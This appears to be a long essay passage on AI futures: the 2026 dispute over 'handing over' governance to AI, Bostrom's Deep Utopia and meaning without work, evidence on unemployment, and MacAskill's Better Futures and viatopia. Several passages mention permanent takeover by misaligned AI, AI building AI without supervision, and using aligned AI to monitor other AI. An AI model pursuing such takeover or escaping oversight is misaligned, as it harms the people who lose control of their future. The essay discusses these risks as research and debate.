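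Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, argues that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), who quotes him in *Handing over humanity*, objects that it's unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Alexander's argument depends mainly on the condition that people have confirmed the AI is fully aligned. If they could be certain of this, refusing its help would be hard to defend, but the incidents of 2026 show how far developers are from that certainty.

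The argument reached a wider public on 25 November, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources as saying that many people inside Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers. Mills also listed remarks by Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even where AI would make better decisions.

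Rival executives took the opposing position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he, too, called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from having AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, and said he had mixed views on that. He would accept limits on AI that builds other AI without enough supervision, and on uses that destroy jobs too quickly. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human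 control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

Observers disagree about whether to believe Dario Amodei's denial that he wants humans to surrender free will to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the denial didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

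Most of the quoted remarks fit the distinction between governing and performing tasks, since an AI that brakes a car isn't governing anyone. The exception is Amodei's 2024 suggestion that AI systems might one day hand out resources to people, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. But he offered it as one possible economy, not as a recommendation.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would be an alternative to handing control to a superintelligence, if somebody could set and enforce it. The researcher Boaz Barak hopes that people can stay in control by using aligned AI to monitor other AI, but Mowshowitz points out that this would need a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how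 to set. Mowshowitz dislikes the idea of a handover, but the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

Nearly everyone in the dispute rejects rule by AI, so it matters at what point an AI's tasks amount to governing. An AI that decides one loan application is completing a task. If the same AI decides every loan in a country, it largely determines which businesses exist. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics. That would resemble the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a ban on government by AI might not prevent it.

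## Bostrom's Deep Utopia: life when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks how people could spend their time well if machines did everything better than they did. He assumes that people build superintelligence safely and use it well, but he doesn't forecast that they will. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he said he leaves out alignment, politics and the treatment of conscious machines because somebody should eventually ask what people would do once they had dealt with those problems.

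The book is a thought experiment, and Bostrom compares it to a particle accelerator, which creates extreme conditions to reveal what things are made of. A job today gives someone money, company, something to do, and evidence that other people need them. These usually come together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. In Bostrom's imagined world, people could have some of them without the others.

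### Why learn Spanish?

Suppose a nurse studies Spanish for half an hour every evening. She will get a bonus for it, and she wants to talk to her patients and to her mother-in-law in Seville.

In a world without scarcity, the bonus no longer matters to the nurse, because she already has everything it could buy. But the hospital still needs nurses, and some patients speak only Spanish, so she still has a reason to learn it. In a world without jobs, machines look after the patients in flawless Spanish, but she still has to study if she wants to speak to her mother-in-law in Seville without an interpreter.

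That reason disappears in a "technologically mature" world, where people have developed nearly every technology that is physically possible. An AI could edit the nurse's brain overnight, and she would wake up fluent. Bostrom explains in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025) that this would be hard because the AI would have to read the connections between her brain cells, work out what they encode, and change perhaps billions of them without damaging her memories or personality. Once it could do that, her evening study would have no practical use.

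Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental". Tiny machines could keep people fit while they slept, so nobody would need to exercise. Even raising children might need no effort from parents. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could parent so well that people who did some of the parenting themselves would be "slightly harming" their child. In a further stage, which Bostrom calls a "plastic" world, people could also redesign their own minds. The nurse could then give herself the satisfaction that comes from years of study without having studied.

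According to Hammerton's review *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a relatively superficial problem. His answer is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) highlights one of his better points, that children and pensioners don't have jobs and nobody thinks they have failed. Most of the book is about the harder problem of living in a world where hardly any effort is useful, which Bostrom calls "deep redundancy".

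### Feeling fulfilled and having a purpose

Bostrom borrows an example from Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*. As Chace retells it, a character called Peer has rewired his mind to delight in carving perfect chair legs. He has made hundreds of thousands of them without ever feeling bored, although his life is still boring.

Peer feels fulfilled, but anyone who could edit their own mind could feel that way. Having a purpose is different from feeling fulfilled. Bostrom describes it as pursuing something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. So whether Peer has a purpose depends partly on whether his chair legs are worth making, and he can't change that by adjusting his feelings.

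The philosopher Susan Wolf makes a similar distinction in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf, 2010). She argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can act on it. The nurse could love medicine and be right that health is worth caring about, but in Bostrom's world a machine would be better at anything she could do for the sick.

If only feelings matter, the ability to edit minds already solves the problem. The rest of Bostrom's argument is for people who think Peer is missing something.

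### Five layers of reply

Bostrom suggests five things that these people's lives could still contain. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* treats them as answers to increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

Bostrom starts with pleasure, which mature technology could make intense and lasting without the harm that drugs do. This answers the fear of misery and boredom. Bostrom thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly, and says it might even be the most important part of a good future. But it leaves the worry that people would become contented blobs whose happiness isn't about anything.

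Rich experience adds something to take pleasure in, such as great art or a scientific truth. With an improved mind, the nurse could get more out of a Spanish poem than any critic today. She would still be a spectator, and over a very long life she might run out of new things to admire. Bostrom replies that some pleasures don't depend on novelty. He says a cup of tea can be as good on someone's 200th birthday as it was a century earlier.

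Activity for its own sake makes her a participant. She might study Spanish because she enjoys puzzling over verbs, even if she never uses them. But nothing depends on her finishing the chapter, and on a day when she doesn't feel like studying, she has no reason to.

The nurse could give herself an artificial purpose by deciding to pass an exam without brain editing. Golfers similarly want to get the ball in the hole with a club, so carrying it there by hand doesn't count. The philosopher Bernard Suits called such projects games, defining them as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". They bring back effort and the possibility of failure. The goal remains arbitrary, but people still care about it. Kirkus Reviews repeats Bostrom's observation that more people cheer a football goal than the eradication of a disease.

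Astral Codex Ten questions whether sport would stay exciting. If a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after a given training programme, a weightlifting contest would have little suspense. Chess is more popular than ever, even though computers have beaten the best players for over twenty years. This only partly answers the objection, because a program that can beat both players still can't predict which of them will blunder.

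Culture and tradition give people purposes they haven't simply invented for themselves. The nurse's mother-in-law may be touched by her effort to learn Spanish, and a machine can't make that effort for the nurse. Bostrom argues more generally that if you care about someone who wants you to do something yourself, you have a real reason to do it. Religious rituals and family traditions can also give people reasons to act themselves, since having robots perform them wouldn't keep them going. He thinks parents have a similar reason to raise their own children, because a robot that replaced a parent would break an existing relationship, even if it did the job better.

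This is the best of the five replies, but Astral Codex Ten finds some versions of it gimmicky. For example, one person could promise to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend a purpose only by manufacturing a need. The mother-in-law's wish is less artificial, since she would have it anyway. Brain editing might even make the nurse's effort more touching, as hand-knitted jumpers became more personal once machines could knit. But her mother-in-law might come to prefer talking to an AI, and Bostrom concedes that AI companions could become very compelling. Even if she doesn't, this reply offers little to someone who wants to help large numbers of strangers.

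The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. He thinks Bostrom describes what people much like Bostrom would want, even though values will change a great deal and other cultures have cared more about honour or having many descendants. He also doubts that such people would stay rich and in control for long. His point about values makes all five layers less certain, but it also makes the problem less certain, because future people may not mind lacking a purpose. Bayesian Investor notes that some Eastern cultures already discourage attachment to purpose and wonders why Bostrom mentions this only briefly.

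### Stakes, and being needed by others

Many critics believe that people need struggle. Human Progress' *The Psychology of an AI Utopia* (2026) makes this case with the film *Wall-E* and the novel *Brave New World*, in which comfort leaves people passive. But the government in *Brave New World* also conditions children from infancy and suppresses art and love, none of which abundance requires. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that human brains evolved in an age of scarcity, so radical abundance could make people worse off. It recommends that communities decide democratically how much is "enough" and favour AI tools over AI agents that make decisions for people. Such limits would preserve some useful work. But if a community protected its doctors' sense of purpose by refusing a machine that could cure a disease, patients would stay ill.

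Danger is easier to bring back. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without the helpful machines, where a climber who falls into a crevasse might die. The climb would then have serious stakes, but nobody would need the climber to reach the top.

The critics' case is therefore strongest on the loss of being needed. A nurse on a night shift knows that someone will suffer if she doesn't turn up. None of Bostrom's layers makes her needed like this, except in the small way that her mother-in-law wants her company. The philosopher Harvey Lederman takes this loss seriously in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*. He first considers the loss of discovery and decides it matters less than he once thought. If aliens turned out to have found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he still saved people here. But work that meets other people's needs seems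 good in itself, and Lederman thinks everyone should agree that its disappearance would be a real loss.

He denies that it would be a loss overall. Many people dislike their jobs, and he finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because you would lose the chance to be a hero. This seems right as a reply to anyone who wants suffering to continue, but it doesn't show that the nurse would be wrong to feel useless. Lederman compares his own sadness to grief for the dying dialects of an Italian valley, where old people miss the way they used to speak but wouldn't go back to the hunger of that time.

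Hammerton describes a related dispute about what makes a life meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has a theory that a meaningful life requires producing something of value, which people couldn't do if machines always did it better. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. He develops a theory on which it could be, but Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

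Amodei is less worried. In his 2024 essay he points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and video games although others are much better at them, and he expects people to find meaning mostly in their relationships. Lederman quotes his argument that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting was meaningless.

The hunting example is a useful warning against trusting our imagination, but people who gave up hunting found other work that somebody needed. The comparison with the world's best has a similar problem. An average nurse doesn't mind that a better one exists, because the better one is busy with other patients, but an AI could run a copy of itself for every patient. Amodei's reply works well for swimming, which people do mainly for themselves, but much less well for nursing.

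### Cowen: too much meaning for now

The economist Tyler Cowen expects the opposite problem. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk he gave at Google DeepMind on 8 July, he predicts that people will be "drenched in meaning" to the point of exhaustion, because they will have to rebuild practically every institution. The United States took 40 years to make the best use of electricity. He expects the same process to take less time with AI, but more than a year or two.

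Cowen doesn't expect mass unemployment. He thinks many people will gather data for AI systems, take part in medical experiments, or help other countries adopt AI on their own terms. He also expects people to insist on arguing about who should govern them, even if AI could argue better. He expects people to get more leisure eventually, but for now, he thinks, those who learn to use AI early gain so much that they work harder. At 64, he doubts he will live to see that leisure unless AI greatly extends his life.

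This claim is mainly about timing. Cowen allows that people may sit around playing the flute in "some very distant future", which is the future Bostrom is asking about. If AI advances much faster than institutions can change, the busy period could be short. People can also be busy without having a purpose. A translator who works twice as many hours because AI has halved her rates may be exhausted without finding her life any more meaningful.

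Cowen is also describing the winners. He thinks about two-thirds of the well-paid London professionals who succeed by following the rules could lose that position over 20 to 25 years, though he expects them to find other decent jobs. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, is more concerned about people who lose their work while most others still have theirs. A common reply is that they can find community, status and achievement in hobbies or volunteering, but Scripter argues that people can't simply exchange one source of meaning for another, because they have built their identities around particular work.

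### What happens to people without work

The best-known study of job loss was done in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929–30. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village in the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of its 478 families depended on unemployment payments. They published *Marienthal* in 1933. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell from 3,210 in 1929 to 1,666 in 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them.

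Poverty explains part of this. The families who were coping best had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult equivalent, while the most apathetic had 19. The rules also discouraged activity, since people could lose their benefits for doing odd jobs, as one man did for playing the harmonica for money.

Later researchers could separate the loss of work from the loss of income. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann used a German survey that interviewed the same working-age men every year from 1984 to 1989. They compared each man with himself over time, which ruled out the explanation that unhappy men were simply more likely to lose their jobs. Unemployment greatly lowered life satisfaction, and lost income accounted for only a small part of the fall. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004), who followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years, found that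 on average people didn't fully recover even after they found new jobs.

An experiment gives even clearer evidence that work can matter apart from pay. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. The work improved their mental wellbeing much more than the money alone did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. But people in a refugee camp have little else to do, so work may add less to the lives of people with many other options.

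A small amount of paid work may be enough to protect mental health. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) analysed surveys of about 71,000 people in Britain and found that moving from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less reduced the risk of mental health problems by about 30 per cent on average. Longer hours brought no clear further benefit. Eight hours is about half the working week that Keynes imagined, so a society that still had a little useful work could share it out widely.

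Retired people and lottery winners fare much better than the unemployed. Retirement can look harmful because some people retire when they become ill. To avoid this problem, Aspen Gorry and colleagues (2018) used the ages at which Americans become eligible for pensions, and found that retirement improved both life satisfaction and health. A 1978 study found that lottery winners were no happier than their neighbours, but it included only 22 winners. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draws. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. The effect on day-to-day happiness was smaller. But most of these winners hadn't given up work. In related Swedish research, winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1 per cent of the prize.

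Stigma helps explain why retirement is much easier than unemployment. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they officially retired, although they had already stopped working. The main change was that nobody expected them to have a job any more. Choice also matters, since another German study found that involuntary retirement lowered life satisfaction.

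In a society where no one worked, nobody would look down on the jobless, and losing a job wouldn't feel like a personal failure. Studies of unemployment therefore probably overstate how bad such a society would be. British research by Andrew Clark (2003) supports this, since it found that unemployment hurt people less in regions where more of their neighbours were also out of work. Marienthal is a reason for caution, because people there became apathetic even though most of the village was unemployed. But they were also poor and had lost their jobs against their will.

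The evidence from retirement, in turn, may be too encouraging. Many retired people look after grandchildren or sick relatives, so their families still need them. No one in these studies has lived with machines that could do all of that better.

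## MacAskill and Cave: whether to aim at a utopia at all

While Bostrom asks what people in a rich, safe world would do all day, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in the essay series *Better Futures*, asks how good such a world would be compared with what it could have been. He thinks it might well achieve less than a tenth of its potential, even if everyone in it were happy. MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He wrote two of the essays with Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at the research organisation Forethought.

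### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill's model multiplies two numbers, survival and flourishing. Survival is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that destroys nearly all the value of its future, such as extinction or a permanent takeover by misaligned AI. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a percentage of the best future it could realistically reach. He puts survival above 80 per cent and flourishing below 10 per cent. The table starts from 80 per cent and 10 per cent.

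| Change | Survival | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Flourishing rises by a quarter | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Flourishing doubles | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Flourishing is perfect | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Ending all risk of catastrophe adds 2 points, while perfect flourishing adds 72, or 36 times as much. With survival at *S* and flourishing at *F*, the ratio between these two gains is

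*S* × (1 − *F*) ÷ [*F* × (1 − *S*)].

The ratio is 1 when *S* and *F* are equal, so there is always more to gain from raising whichever is lower. MacAskill's conclusion therefore depends on his estimates of the two. Eli Lifland of the AI 2040 team gives a race to superintelligence a 25 per cent chance of avoiding AI takeover and a 10 per cent chance of a great future. If only a great future counts as flourishing, the chance of survival is 25 per cent and the chance of flourishing given survival is 40 per cent. Ending the risk of takeover would then add 30 points, and perfect flourishing only 15. Lifland's figures for a verified slowdown with China are 72 and 42 per cent. In that case the order reverses, and ending the risk of takeover would add about 16 points while perfect flourishing would add 30. So MacAskill's advice may suit a world that has the danger partly under control better than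 one that is racing.

The model also treats the two factors as separate. MacAskill points out that a world that needs rescuing is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average. If the futures rescued from catastrophe achieved only 5 per cent of their potential, ending all risk would raise expected value from 8 to 9 per cent, rather than to 10.

How easily people can change each factor matters as much as the possible gain. On MacAskill's figures, one more percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as one more point of survival. But he thinks flourishing is probably harder to improve, which he considers the best argument against his view. Nobody has a tested method for giving a civilisation better values, whereas engineers know roughly how to make a laboratory safer. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work have similar priority.

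### What could be wrong with a pleasant world

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, on Earth and beyond, who are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and machines hardly suffer. They argue that even this world could lose most of the value it might have had.

Their first reason is historical. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that these things were wrong. Today farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think may outweigh most or all of humanity's gains in wellbeing. Someone who doesn't care about animals can usually name another disaster, such as the millions of children who die each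 year from diseases that are easy to prevent. If the present is seriously flawed on nearly every moral view, a rich future could easily be too.

The treatment of digital minds is one example, since neither treating them as property nor giving them the vote is obviously safe. If conscious software exists one day, it may greatly outnumber people. Owners might treat these minds like any other program, leaving them with much worse lives than they could have. But giving them the vote could soon let them control society, which would be a disaster on any view that puts special weight on human values.

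Space raises a similar problem, because the first wave of settlement may claim almost everything humanity can ever reach. If the first to arrive keep what they claim, a few people could own most of the universe. Dividing it equally would give large shares to people who would waste them or use them to do harm. Leaving other stars alone would please some environmentalists, but anyone who thinks a planet of good lives is better than bare rock would count it as an enormous loss.

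People could also be wrong about what makes a life good. They might fill the galaxy with machines that feel bliss and do nothing else, which would lose most of the possible value if knowledge and friendship also matter. But if only feelings matter, it would be wasteful to fill the galaxy instead with people who strive, have friends and are sometimes sad.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such flaws do so much damage because the value of a future is more like a product than a sum. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six things that matter. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. In their toy model the scores are random, independent numbers between 0 and 1. With five scores, the expected average is 0.5, but the expected product is 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

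As with the steps of the AI 2040 plan, the odds improve if the scores share a cause, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably divide space more sensibly too. If all five scores were always equal, the expected product would be one-sixth, or 17 per cent. Multiplication also suits a mistake that every community makes, which can spoil everything, better than it suits a local flaw. If one planet in a million is a tyranny, the loss is closer to a millionth.

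The 10 per cent figure itself has a deeper problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value by gambles, so a future is worth 10 per cent if it is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Their view then implies that we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-perfect future and extinction rather than for the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. They also distinguish hoping for the gamble from choosing it, since it may be wrong to risk other people's lives for a better outcome. Many people would not even hope for the gamble, which suggests that they value a common-sense utopia at much more than half of the maximum.

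### A ceiling on value, agreement and trade

Those people may think that value has an upper limit. On this view, a hundred billion happy lives might already achieve 90 per cent of what matters, and filling other galaxies would add little. If the chance of survival were 80 per cent, expected value would be 72 per cent of the maximum. Ending the risk of catastrophe would add 18 percentage points and perfect flourishing only 8, so preventing extinction would again take priority.

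MacAskill and Moorhouse call such views "easygoing" and more demanding ones "fussy", and argue that most plausible views are fussy. For instance, a ceiling on the value of the whole universe hardly matters in practice, because the universe is so large that humanity can change the total only slightly. One more galaxy of good lives would then count for nearly as much as the last. This reply doesn't work against someone who applies the ceiling to humanity's own future. But that person still has to worry about digital minds, because a ceiling on good doesn't limit how much suffering the future can contain.

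Another objection is that people might reach even a narrow target if they aim for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the best future to a small island, which a ship can still reach if its crew navigates well. With time to reflect and good advice from AI, people might come to agree about what is valuable. Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition rests on a similar hope.

Present-day agreement is weak evidence that people will agree later. People who think only feelings matter and people who also value knowledge and friendship now give similar practical advice, because health, money and education help on either view. Once engineers can design new kinds of minds, the two groups will want very different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people will end up aiming at the right target.

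Trade could help even if people never agree. Suppose one group wants Earth left wild and doesn't care about other stars, while another wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. If each controls half of everything, they can swap so that the first group gets all of Earth and the second gets nearly all the stars, which gives both almost everything they wanted. The swap fails if the first group wants every star left wild as well. A group could also threaten to create something the other hates, such as suffering, unless the other hands over resources. A digital mind that belongs to somebody else has nothing to trade, so its treatment depends on whether anyone with property cares about it.

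### Popper and Nozick on blueprints

MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would look like, so committing to one vision of it now "would be a great mistake". Bostrom has made the same point with an example of apes who consider whether to become human and list having a lot of bananas as the main advantage.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument against such plans in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "Utopian engineering", which starts from an ideal society and works back to the steps towards it, with "piecemeal engineering", which looks for the worst present evils and tackles them one at a time. Popper thought the utopian method would lead to dictatorship. Rebuilding a whole society takes strong central rule by a few people, who will have to ignore many complaints, including some that would have shown them the plan was failing.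 If they change everything at once, they can't tell which change caused a bad result. The work may take generations, by which time people may want something else. Since no science can settle what the ideal should be, utopians who disagree may end up fighting.

A superintelligent planner would remove part of this objection, because it could predict a reform's effects much better than any ministry. But better predictions don't determine what people should want, and a ruler who trusts the predictions has even less reason to listen to complaints.

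MacAskill's examples bring out a weakness in Popper's method of piecemeal reform, which works best on evils that somebody complains about. A digital mind designed to enjoy serving its makers won't complain, and neither will its makers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that future people could also change their own preferences and be perfectly satisfied with a mediocre world. A reformer in that world would need some idea of a better one to notice that anything was wrong.

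In *Protopia*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2026) defends something close to Popper's position for the age of AI. He thinks utopia is impossible, because every solution creates new problems, and undesirable, because one person's utopia would be a prison for someone else. His alternative, "protopia", is a world that gets 1 or 2 per cent better each year. Over a century, that would make it 2.7 to 7.2 times as good, if goodness can compound like money. Kelly cares most that each round of problems and solutions leaves people with slightly more options.

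This describes most past progress well. It fits less well with Amodei's scenario of a century of progress in ten years, and least well with decisions that people can make only once. For example, if a few companies have already claimed the reachable stars, slightly improving the law the next year won't reverse those claims.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes a utopia that allows many kinds of community instead of prescribing one. He asks readers to imagine that anyone can create a world, and that anyone in it can leave for another. The worlds that last are those whose members can't imagine one they would rather live in. The nearest real-world equivalent is a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, strict or permissive, and a minimal state protects their right to leave. Nozick thought people differ too much for one community to be best for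 all of them, and that trying many kinds and abandoning the failures works better than designing one in advance.

Nozick's framework offers some protection against MacAskill's worry. If a thousand communities each make their own rules for digital minds, a bad rule harms only some of them, and the others can see the result. But variety also makes it nearly certain that some community will do something terrible, and the right to leave doesn't help those who can't use it, such as young children or minds that somebody owns. Nozick's theory of property is also a problem. Roughly, he allowed people to take unowned things as long as this leaves nobody worse off. A company could therefore claim a distant galaxy, since nobody was using it and nobody would be worse off, and then claim the next one for the same reason.

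### Viatopia

MacAskill's alternative to a blueprint for utopia is "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that in viatopia the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral views would flourish, many futures would still be possible, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. People can agree to aim for viatopia before they agree on which future to pursue from there.

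The last essay in the series, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), lists actions that could help, some by keeping options open and others by steering society towards a better path. It warns that many of them may prove misguided or even harmful.

| Keeping options open | Steering |
|---|---|
| Prevent autocracy after AGI | Improve the governance of any project that builds superintelligence |
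| Delay claims on resources in space | Work out fair rules for dividing them |
| Give new laws and institutions an expiry date | Decide what rights AI systems should have |
| Slow the intelligence explosion | Give AI good values as well as obedience |

Countries could start governing space with a single treaty clause that makes any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Limits on mining and settlement could take effect later, for instance once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is an encouraging precedent because it froze rival claims to the continent without deciding between them. But hardly anyone could make money in Antarctica, whereas Forethought notes that a country that captured most of the sun's energy could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them.

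The idea of expiry dates goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Members started negotiating permanent agreements five years later, and these took effect four years after that. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

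A fixed number of years may be the wrong way to set when a law expires, however. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a million-fold in twenty years, so even a temporary law could cover nearly everything important that ever happens. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of work. The review would then come sooner if AI sped up, but people would have less time to prepare for it.

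Keeping options open also favours some people over others. A ban on settling space favours people who want it left alone, for as long as the ban lasts. Waiting to decide on rights for AI leaves its owners in charge in the meantime. Some methods of delay also create new dangers. Forethought suggests that a country with a large lead could slow down and still stay ahead, but admits that the same lead could let that country dominate everyone else. Forethought therefore wants several companies or allied governments to share the power.

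The vaguest part of viatopia is who would bring it about. One commenter on Forethought's newsletter objects to the word "we", arguing that if people could calmly discuss where they want to go, they would have done so already. On this view, the hope for a useful consensus is itself utopian. MacAskill can reply that viatopia needs agreement on much less than a blueprint does, since people who disagree about the best future can still agree not to close it off. But people who expect to win an early contest for control have much less reason to wait than those who expect to lose.

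### Cave's new utopianism

In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), Stephen Cave, who directs academic work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, gives more weight to having a goal. He argues that avoiding an apocalypse isn't enough, and that if AGI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. Drawing on the turmoil of the twentieth century, he proposes a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope".

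After the twentieth century, humility is the natural starting point. Popper saw governments sacrifice millions of people to plans that their leaders felt sure of, and AI would give the next such government far better tools for surveillance and force. In AI policy, humility would mean favouring reforms that people can reverse and goals they can revise, which is much the same as Forethought's case for expiry dates.

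Hope is needed as well as humility, because humility alone gives people no reason to prefer one safe future to another. A government could avoid every catastrophe and still use AI mainly to sell advertising. Cave's stated aim is for AGI to help establish the conditions for human flourishing. If "conditions" means things like health, security and free time, this is more definite than viatopia but still leaves people to choose their own lives. It is also harder to disagree with than a blueprint, which is both a strength and a weakness. Musk and his critics could all endorse human flourishing, so agreeing on that aim wouldn't settle whether to tax robots or let a few companies own them. Pragmatism could help settle such questions if it ties each hope to a step that people can take and check, which Keynes never did for distribution.

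Socialists have had the same argument for much longer. McManus (2026) recalls in *Utopia and the socialist imagination* that Karl Marx mocked utopians for writing recipes for the cookshops of the future. McManus reviews a new book by David Albertson and Jason Blakely that defends utopian thought as hope without guarantees, between blind optimism and resignation. Cave takes a similar position. Because Marx refused to write such recipes, his followers took power without a detailed plan and had to improvise institutions that nobody had examined beforehand. Detailed visions are useful partly because critics can find the mistakes before anyone acts on the plans.

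### Whose interests the visions serve

Some critics object more to the people who promote these visions than to the visions themselves. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build AGI grew out of seven related ideologies, whose initials make up the name. These include transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings with technology, effective altruism, and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority. MacAskill is a leading advocate of the last two. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics. They say the promise of a utopia for everyone lets companies concentrate power and avoid responsibility for the harm they already do to people such as poorly paid data labelers. They want engineers to build systems with a limited purpose instead, because they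 think nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) calls talk of superintelligence an "apparatus of power". He mostly discusses warnings of doom, which he says cast company heads as humanity's reluctant guardians and draw attention away from people such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance. The science writer Philip Ball likewise describes extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. The criticism also applies to utopias. The anthropologist Giles Crouch (2026) says in *Every Era Gets Its Utopia. Ours Comes With an App* that they exist mostly to "legitimize the present".

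Parts of this case are weaker than others. O'Sullivan thinks the doom story serves companies that want little regulation, but one of his examples, an American executive order that has since been revoked, put its toughest duties on developers of the largest models. The TESCREAL label covers both people building superintelligence and people who want to stop them, so it can't explain much about why anyone is building it. Torres still used it in September 2026, in *AI Safety, Explained*, for people publicising a resignation from Anthropic over AI safety. A link to eugenics doesn't show that a present-day argument is wrong, though it is a good reason to look closely at any theory that ranks lives by their value.

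The point about testing would be just as strong if every company head had good motives. MacAskill's model also carries a serious danger, whatever his intentions. If perfecting the future is worth 36 times as much as preventing catastrophe, somebody could use that number to justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, which is what Popper feared. MacAskill rejects this use of it and denies that people should always maximise the good whatever the means, but a less scrupulous reader could accept the number and ignore that limit.

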